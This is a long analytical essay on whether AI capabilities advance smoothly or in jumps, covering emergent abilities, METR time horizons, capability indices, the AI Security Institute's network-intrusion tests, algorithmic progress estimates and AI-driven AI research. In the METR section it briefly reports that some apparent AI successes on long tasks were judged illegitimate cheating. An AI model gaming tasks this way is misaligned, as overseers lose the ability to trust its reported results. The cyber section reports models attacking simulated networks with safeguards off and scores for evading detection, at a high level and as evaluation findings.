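*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) presents evidence that scoring does not fully explain abrupt gains. It compares models by their loss rather than their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved. That value was about the same regardless of model size or amount of training data, and the pattern appeared even with scores that give partial credit.

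The paper writes performance on such a task, with guessing counted as zero, as

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f(L)$ increases as the loss falls. Because loss falls smoothly with scale, the threshold corresponds to a critical model size. Performance doesn't have to leap there. It may start to rise gently, but even a gentle start would surprise anyone who had only seen the flat part of the curve.

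The critical size is very sensitive to where the threshold lies. By Hoffmann's formula with unlimited data, a model needs about 41 billion parameters to get within 0.10 of the floor and about 56 billion to get within 0.09, so an error of 0.01 in locating the threshold changes the required size by more than a third. Loss on ordinary text is also an imperfect guide to ability. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the link between the two can break down completely when a task differs from the training data.

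A flat score can also hide changes that cancel out. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) groups test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then better, while performance on easy questions improved, got worse, and then improved steadily. The two trends offset each other for a while, so the overall score barely moved. It rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo could predict roughly where the rise would come by fitting the groups separately.

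One of the survey's other methods for predicting emergence, PassUntil, lets a model try a problem until it succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts scores zero on a normal test, but with enough attempts researchers can measure its success rate and track how that rate changes as models grow. An ability that seems to appear suddenly may therefore be predictable with finer measurement. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' view for tasks where small models occasionally succeed. If small models fail every attempt, researchers have no trend to extrapolate.

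### Broad measures of ability

Individual tests quickly become too easy for new models, so researchers combine many of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks (standard tests), with at least four for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. Success on harder benchmarks counts for more. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, fixed at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *GPT-5.5-Cyber Launches With Independent AISI Evaluation and MRC Open Networking Standard* (2026). Across these three models, scores rose 20 points in 14 months and then 9 points in about nine months, with no sign of a leap.

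METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without help, measures progress in the length of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and record how long they take.
2. Have the AI system attempt each of more than a hundred tasks, usually six times.
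3. Fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a human needs.
4. Read off the task length at which the chance is 50%. This is the system's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon therefore means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that the system works for two hours.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the trend from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Growth has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period, or 3.6-fold growth a year, but 130.8 days from 2023 onwards, or almost sevenfold growth a year. After a small correction, the 130.8-day figure becomes about 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

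This change of slope surprised some experienced forecasters. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an earlier median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that part of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that developers cannot keep increasing the computation they use for it so quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their total.

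METR can no longer test that prediction well. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cheating is also a problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR could therefore miss a sudden jump beyond 16 hours, or record one that did not happen.

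Other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures, including the Epoch index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics score. It found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of them, and linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

But progress can accelerate without a discontinuity. A year of progress at METR's newer rate equals about 18 months at its long-run rate, so each year puts progress about six months further ahead of the old trend. At that pace, the lead would take about 20 years to reach ten years, the size of a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' method. The faster rate matters a great deal for forecasts, but it is far more gradual than the leap Yudkowsky describes.

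METR's results also show a weakness in the 50-step example. If every step carried the same independent risk of error, all tasks of the same length would be about equally hard. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore came from a missing skill rather than random errors. Gaining such a skill could turn a group of failures into successes.

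### Google's steady index

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computation and more organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research and development but has not significantly accelerated it as a whole.

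How abrupt progress looks depends on which models one compares. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model scores 53 on an independent index, up from 30 seven months earlier for Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash range. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, so Argon brought Google level with a competitor without moving the whole field ahead.

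The steady trend may not last. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to conflict with the October report, but they could both be right if AI is doing more of the work while the remaining problems get harder.

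METR spent three months examining the same question at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary of the November assessment, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. METR called its estimate subjective, and Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative.

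### A network no model could break into

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route open.

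AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results in December. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to the same article. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected its test to last "for a lot longer".

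The conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

A less dramatic change in the model can turn no successes into all successes. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's zero successes also came from 12 runs, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. For a 50-step attack in which any error makes the attack fail, those rates correspond to 99.5% and 97% reliability per step. A sixfold reduction in errors could therefore explain the result, though the real change may have been much larger.

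The models also differ in more than their date, since the Sol models seem to be a cheaper line than the Astra models. Artificial Analysis' prices imply that GPT-6.1 Sol costs less than a quarter as much per task as GPT-6 Astra. The comparison therefore does not show the effect of one ordinary step within a single series of models.

A separate test suggests that the improvement was uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports a sharp overall rise in ability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But their scores for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, were almost the same, at 51% and 52%. Zero Energy had no defenders, so it did not test evasion. The gap between the two models might have been smaller against an active security team.

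### The mathematics results

Mathematics changed just as quickly. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the interviewers asked the mathematician Daniel Litt whether AI could ever solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

Another result lets us roughly measure the jump. Multiplying two large $n$ by $n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^{\omega}$ steps. Mathematicians lowered their best figure for $\omega$ from 2.807 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowers it to 2.25. A proof in November showed that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

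The size of this discontinuity by AI Impacts' formula depends heavily on the trend used. The improvement would have taken nearly 1,000 years at the average rate from 1990 to 2024, but it came only about 13 years early by the average rate since 1969. Either way, it is at least a moderate discontinuity, though in mathematics rather than in AI. A steadily improving system could have caused it by becoming slightly better than the people who had been stuck on the problem. Famous solved problems are also a biased sample, because AI's failed attempts get little attention.

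In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that continual learning would arrive soon. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

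This is a reasonable basis for expecting faster progress in the parts of AI research that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. It is less convincing for choosing which questions to study, where nobody can score an answer immediately. Other forecasters disagree. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

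### Which measure resembles the human case

A steady index and sudden successes are compatible. Suppose that a model with ability $a$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $d$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(a-d)}}.$$

If ability rises by ten points a year, success on a single task goes from 5% to 50% in one year and to 95% in the next. A broad index averages many tasks of different difficulty. At any time, success rates are rising on some tasks while others are still near zero or already near 100%, so the average rises smoothly.

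People cite achievements such as aircraft and nuclear power to show how far humans surpass chimpanzees. These are successes at very hard tasks, and chimpanzees score zero on all of them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy. Success at hard tasks is therefore a closer comparison than a broad index for the human case as Yudkowsky and Soares present it. A broad index is more like the tests that Herrmann and colleagues gave to apes and toddlers, which showed a much smaller gap.

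Researchers cannot build a broad index of ability for human evolution, because extinct species cannot take tests. The closest equivalent to METR's task lengths is the number of steps needed to make a stone tool. The maximum rose from 7 to 18 over the past 600,000 years, or about 1.4 doublings. AI time horizons now grow by the same factor in roughly six months. Steps and hours are different units, but both records reflect how long a chain of actions a mind can complete, and both can be explained without a sudden change in the mind itself.

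Yudkowsky infers from what humans have achieved that some small change made their minds far more capable. The AI results weaken this inference, because AI models have abruptly begun to succeed at hard tasks while improving fairly steadily on broad measures. The results are less reassuring about the future, because steady progress on a broad measure does little to predict when AI will become able to do a particular dangerous task, and AI can turn a new ability into results much faster than early humans could.

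## Whether small design changes have produced large jumps in AI

AI improved fairly steadily on broad measures while developers were changing how their models work. If small changes to a mind can have enormous effects, as Yudkowsky argues, some of these changes should have caused jumps. To check, we need to measure the effects of a better design and a bigger budget in the same units.

### Effective compute in practice

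Researchers measure a design change by how much more computation an older method would need to match it. If the old method reaches a certain loss with $C$ operations and the new one reaches it with $C/f$, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is $f$. Effective compute is the actual training computation multiplied by that gain.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this idea to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann's loss formula in which parameters and data become more effective every year. The computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, it fell by a factor of about 22,000. The computation used to train models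 grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than better methods did.

This estimate is rough. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain as large as 22,000 anywhere in their data. Their formula also assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, so it can't show whether the gains came from many small changes or a few large ones.

### The transformer

The best-known design change is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Most earlier language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which read text one token at a time and compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory.

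A transformer instead gives each position in the text direct access to all the earlier ones, through an operation called attention. For each position $i$, the model calculates three lists of numbers: $q_i$ represents what information would be useful there, $k_i$ represents what kind of information the position holds, and $v_i$ is the information itself. Apart from a scaling constant, the output at position $i$ is

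$$\sum_{j \leq i} w_{ij} v_j, \quad \text{where} \quad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \leq i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}.$$

The central idea fits on one line. The better $q_i$ matches $k_j$, the more position $j$ contributes. During training, a computer can calculate these contributions for every position at once, which suits modern chips well.

Ho and colleagues estimate that adopting the transformer was equivalent to using about 7 times as much computation (95% interval 3 to 46), or to nearly two years of progress in methods at the usual rate. They also mention an earlier comparison in which a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less computation to match a 2014 translation model.

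The estimates may differ so much because the gain depends on the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They fitted these curves, where $C$ is the number of operations in training and 1.9 is the loss that no model could remove:

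$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}.$$

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as computation grows. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the computation each design needs gives a gain of about

$$f(C) = 0.00024 \times C^{0.28},$$

where $C$ is now the LSTM's computation. The results are:

| Computation | LSTM's loss | Transformer's loss | Transformer's gain |
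|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 |
| $10^{18}$ | 4.37 | 3.73 | 26 |
| $10^{20}$ | 3.71 | 3.09 | 93 |
| $10^{22}$ | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 |

The same design change gives a 7-fold gain in a small model and a 340-fold gain in a large one. If the curves continue below the range of the experiments, they cross at about $10^{13}$ operations, where a researcher comparing the two designs would see no benefit. Similarly, a gene like ARHGAP11B could help only in a brain able to support the extra neurons.

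But the transformer's loss is about 0.6 lower than the LSTM's in every row. Its gain in computation grows because the LSTM's curve is nearly flat at large scales, so even a small reduction in the LSTM's loss would take an enormous amount of extra computation. A gain of 340 therefore doesn't mean that the transformer is 340 times as capable.

The last row also relies on extending the curves about five powers of ten beyond the experiments. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. Their estimate of the total gain from all changes up to 2023 ranged from about 500 to about 36,000.

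### Compute-optimal training and mixtures of experts

Hoffmann's finding that developers should increase parameters and data about equally changed how they divided their computation, but not the network itself. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, its advantage over Kaplan's advice is a factor of 1.2 at $10^{20}$ operations and 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, their figure for a typical leading model in 2023.

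For the amount of computation used to train Chinchilla, the same formula gives about a 14-fold gain. But Kaplan's rule calls for a model with about 800 billion parameters at that scale, and the model that Chinchilla outperformed had only 280 billion. Developers had not followed the rule that far, so the real saving was probably smaller. Ho and colleagues estimate that it was between 2-fold and 4-fold for the leading models of their time.

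In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many parameters while using only a fraction of them at a time. Gundlach and colleagues take the gain to be about 2 at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two higher estimates, of 7 at $10^{22}$ operations and 20 at $10^{20}$. These two estimates differ in size, but in both of the studies they come from, the gain grows with scale.

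Several such changes can add up within one model. According to *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, DeepSeek-V3 needed about a tenth as much computation as Meta's Llama 3, thanks to improvements in attention, a mixture of experts, and training to predict several tokens at once.

### Learning to reason step by step

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers train such a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its reasoning and an answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The underlying network is still a transformer, but it learns differently and writes more before answering.

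Forethought thinks reasoning models were probably the largest single jump in AI performance of the last few years. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate that, on science and mathematics tests, the early reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with about ten times as much computation. But they cost much more to run because they generate so much text for each question.

Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The full version of o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, 13 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored six months earlier. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken just over two years instead of six months, which is a discontinuity of a little over a year and a half by AI Impacts' formula.

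Reasoning training probably works better in larger models, because it needs some correct answers to strengthen. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and tries it $n$ times, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

In 64 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 0.6% chance of producing at least one success to learn from, while a model that succeeds once in 20 tries has a 96% chance. A method that was useless on one generation of models could therefore work well on the next, even if the models had improved gradually. Forethought acknowledges that no one has cleanly measured how the benefit changes with scale.

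The benefits may also continue after training. Forethought reported in November 2026 that some models keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they used on any task in training.

### A few changes, and better data

Gundlach and colleagues combined their results with estimates from other studies to account for progress up to 2023. They reached a total gain of about 3,360, which is roughly the product of three parts:

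- 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 from compute-optimal training
- 2.6 from everything else they included, mainly mixtures of experts

The two largest parts make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes tested, such as different ways to mark word order or keep training stable, each gave less than a 2-fold gain. The changes also overlapped. At small scale, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

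If this is right, much of the steady progress that Ho and colleagues measured came from larger budgets, which increased the benefit of two existing inventions every year. The efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to grow about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers if mixtures of experts are twice as efficient as those transformers at every scale.

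Better data could also account for much of the progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that paired model designs with text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. With $10^{19}$ operations, newer data gave a gain of 12 and newer designs a gain of 3.7. The oldest design was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest design change, the introduction of the transformer. It also leaves out reasoning training. Some design changes mattered mainly because they stopped very large training runs from failing, which small experiments can't show.

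The result still matters for the comparison with human evolution, because both AI systems and, on the cultural account, humans may seem more intelligent partly because they learned from better material.

Ho now thinks that better data and scale-dependent designs both matter, and doubts that either explains everything. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that better software and data together reduce the computation needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

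### What falling prices measure

Prices have fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

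These are the costs of running a model, not of training it, and better design is only one reason they fall:

- **Hardware.** Roodman and Bye found that AI gets cheaper about six times as fast as computing has. If that compares the rates of exponential decline, computing got about 1.5 times cheaper a year. A factor of about 8.5 a year remains for everything else.
- **Data.** Developers can train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computation. This makes existing abilities cheaper but doesn't create new ones.
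- **Pricing.** Companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Prices fall at a rate of about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but only about fivefold two years later. Some companies may also be selling at a loss.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study, estimates that the price of reaching a given score falls between 5-fold and 10-fold each year. It also links about half of the progress on the PhD-level science test to higher spending on running the models, so the best scores have risen partly because people pay for more computation per question.

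### How large the jumps were

Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The last column shows how long that growth would take to produce the same gain as each design change.

| Change | Estimated gain | Equivalent growth in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7 to 350 | 1.2 to 3.6 years |
| Compute-optimal training | 2 to 4 | 5 to 10 months |
| Mixture of experts | 2 to 20 | 5 to 22 months |
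| Reasoning training | About 10 | 17 months |

None of these design changes comes close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Even if the whole 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated had arrived in a single day, it would have equaled only about six years of progress.

These jumps look small partly because computation grows so quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a 77-fold gain at the scale of 2017. If computation had doubled only every two years, as Moore's law suggests for computer chips, that gain would have equalled more than 12 years of growth. Whether a design change counts as a large jump therefore depends on how fast computation was already growing.

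Large jumps are rare in technology generally. When AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a jump in AI, it had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace, and knew of several other probable ones. Its later study found more, but the trends were hand-picked, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary technologies jump. AI Impacts concluded that someone who expects a jump in AI needs a specific reason to think AI is different.

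One reason to expect a large jump in AI is the "one algorithm" argument. If intelligence depends on a single simple idea, researchers might find it in one step, and because the idea is so valuable, that step would bring enormous progress. People who find this plausible point out that evolution reached human intelligence fairly quickly, or that the mental skills needed for the board game Go may be nearly all that many other intellectual activities require. AI Impacts replies that society has invented many simple and valuable things, yet large jumps are still rare.

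In a second version of the argument, researchers have already found the algorithm and only need more hardware to run it, so progress would probably be gradual. The transformer fits this version fairly well because it is simple and general, and its advantage has grown as developers trained larger models. This small design change had a very large effect, but much of it arrived over several years.

### The gap in learning efficiency

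People learn from far less experience than AI models do, which is the best reason to think a large jump is still possible. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data.

Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 14,000 times as many as the words a child hears by age 13. A larger model would hardly close this gap. Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI* summarises a talk in which Patel uses Hoffmann's formula to show that even infinitely many parameters would help only a little. In Chinchilla's case, the parameter term contributes 0.083 to the loss and the data term 0.163. With infinitely many parameters the first term disappears, so the amount of data $D$ needed for the same loss satisfies

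$$\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} = 0.083 + 0.163.$$

This gives about 320 billion tokens, less than a fivefold reduction. The formula is only a rough summary, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for size alone to explain the difference. So either people have a better way of learning, as Byrnes believes, or the comparison is unfair.

Comparing children with AI models is partly unfair. Children learn from sight, touch and their own actions as well as words, and evolution shaped their brains before they heard anything. A trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, so the long training run may be more like evolution and childhood combined. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

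If a new design closed the data gap between models and people, so that a model of the same size needed 14,000 times less data, training would also take 14,000 times less computation. That equals about six years of growth in training computation at the current rate, which is less than a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. But computation may be the wrong measure. Many jobs have no large collection of examples to train on, and a model that could learn them as people do might quickly become useful in all of them.

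Some researchers are looking for such a design. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops systems that learn how the physical world behaves, rather than mainly predicting text. But a design that scales better than the transformer may perform worse than a well-tuned transformer in the small experiments researchers can afford, so they could overlook it for years.

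If so, its effect would be larger when someone did find it, as Ngo suggested. Had nobody discovered the transformer until now, Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply an immediate 4,400-fold gain, approximately, at $10^{26}$ operations, or about five years of growth, though this extrapolates very far from very small models. Forethought also points out that larger budgets make such discoveries harder to miss, since even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. A better design could stay hidden for a while, but probably not for long after its advantage became large.

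### AI systems that improve AI

AI systems could also search for better designs themselves, and they have already found some improvements. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, made one important calculation in the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by about 1%. The AI-generated method for multiplying matrices from October 2026 is a far bigger achievement in mathematics, and most of the computation in training a model is matrix multiplication. But $n^{2.25}$ describes only how the number of steps grows for very large matrices. Earlier record-setting methods required so much extra computation that nobody used them in practice, so the new exponent doesn't by itself make training cheaper.

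Evidence about wider research ability is mixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch tested six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This fits Google's October finding that AI had not yet significantly accelerated its research as a whole. Neither result shows how well AI would do at the narrower job of testing thousands of small changes to a training method.

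AI may be especially good at improving data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that many past improvements in training text came from choices that automated researchers could test by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. If data has contributed more than design, as the experiment with models from 2019 to 2025 suggests, AI's improvements to data could speed up progress even if AI never invents a new architecture.

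Whether such help leads to runaway progress depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose that doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of AI software by $2^r$. If $r$ is 2, doubling efficiency requires increasing total research by 41%. If $r$ is 0.5, it requires quadrupling it. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so each doubling comes faster than the last if $r$ is above 1 and slower if it is below. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1.

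Ho thinks these estimates contain two errors. They assume software improves about threefold a year, but his own guess is tenfold, which would raise $r$. They also include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work, and correcting this would lower $r$. If the most valuable design changes improve performance only at large scale, AI researchers would need enormous amounts of computation to find and use them, however clever they were. Ho therefore considers runaway progress less likely than he used to, but he still sees about a 15% chance that software will become 100,000 times as efficient within a year. That would equal about seven years of progress at the current growth in computation.
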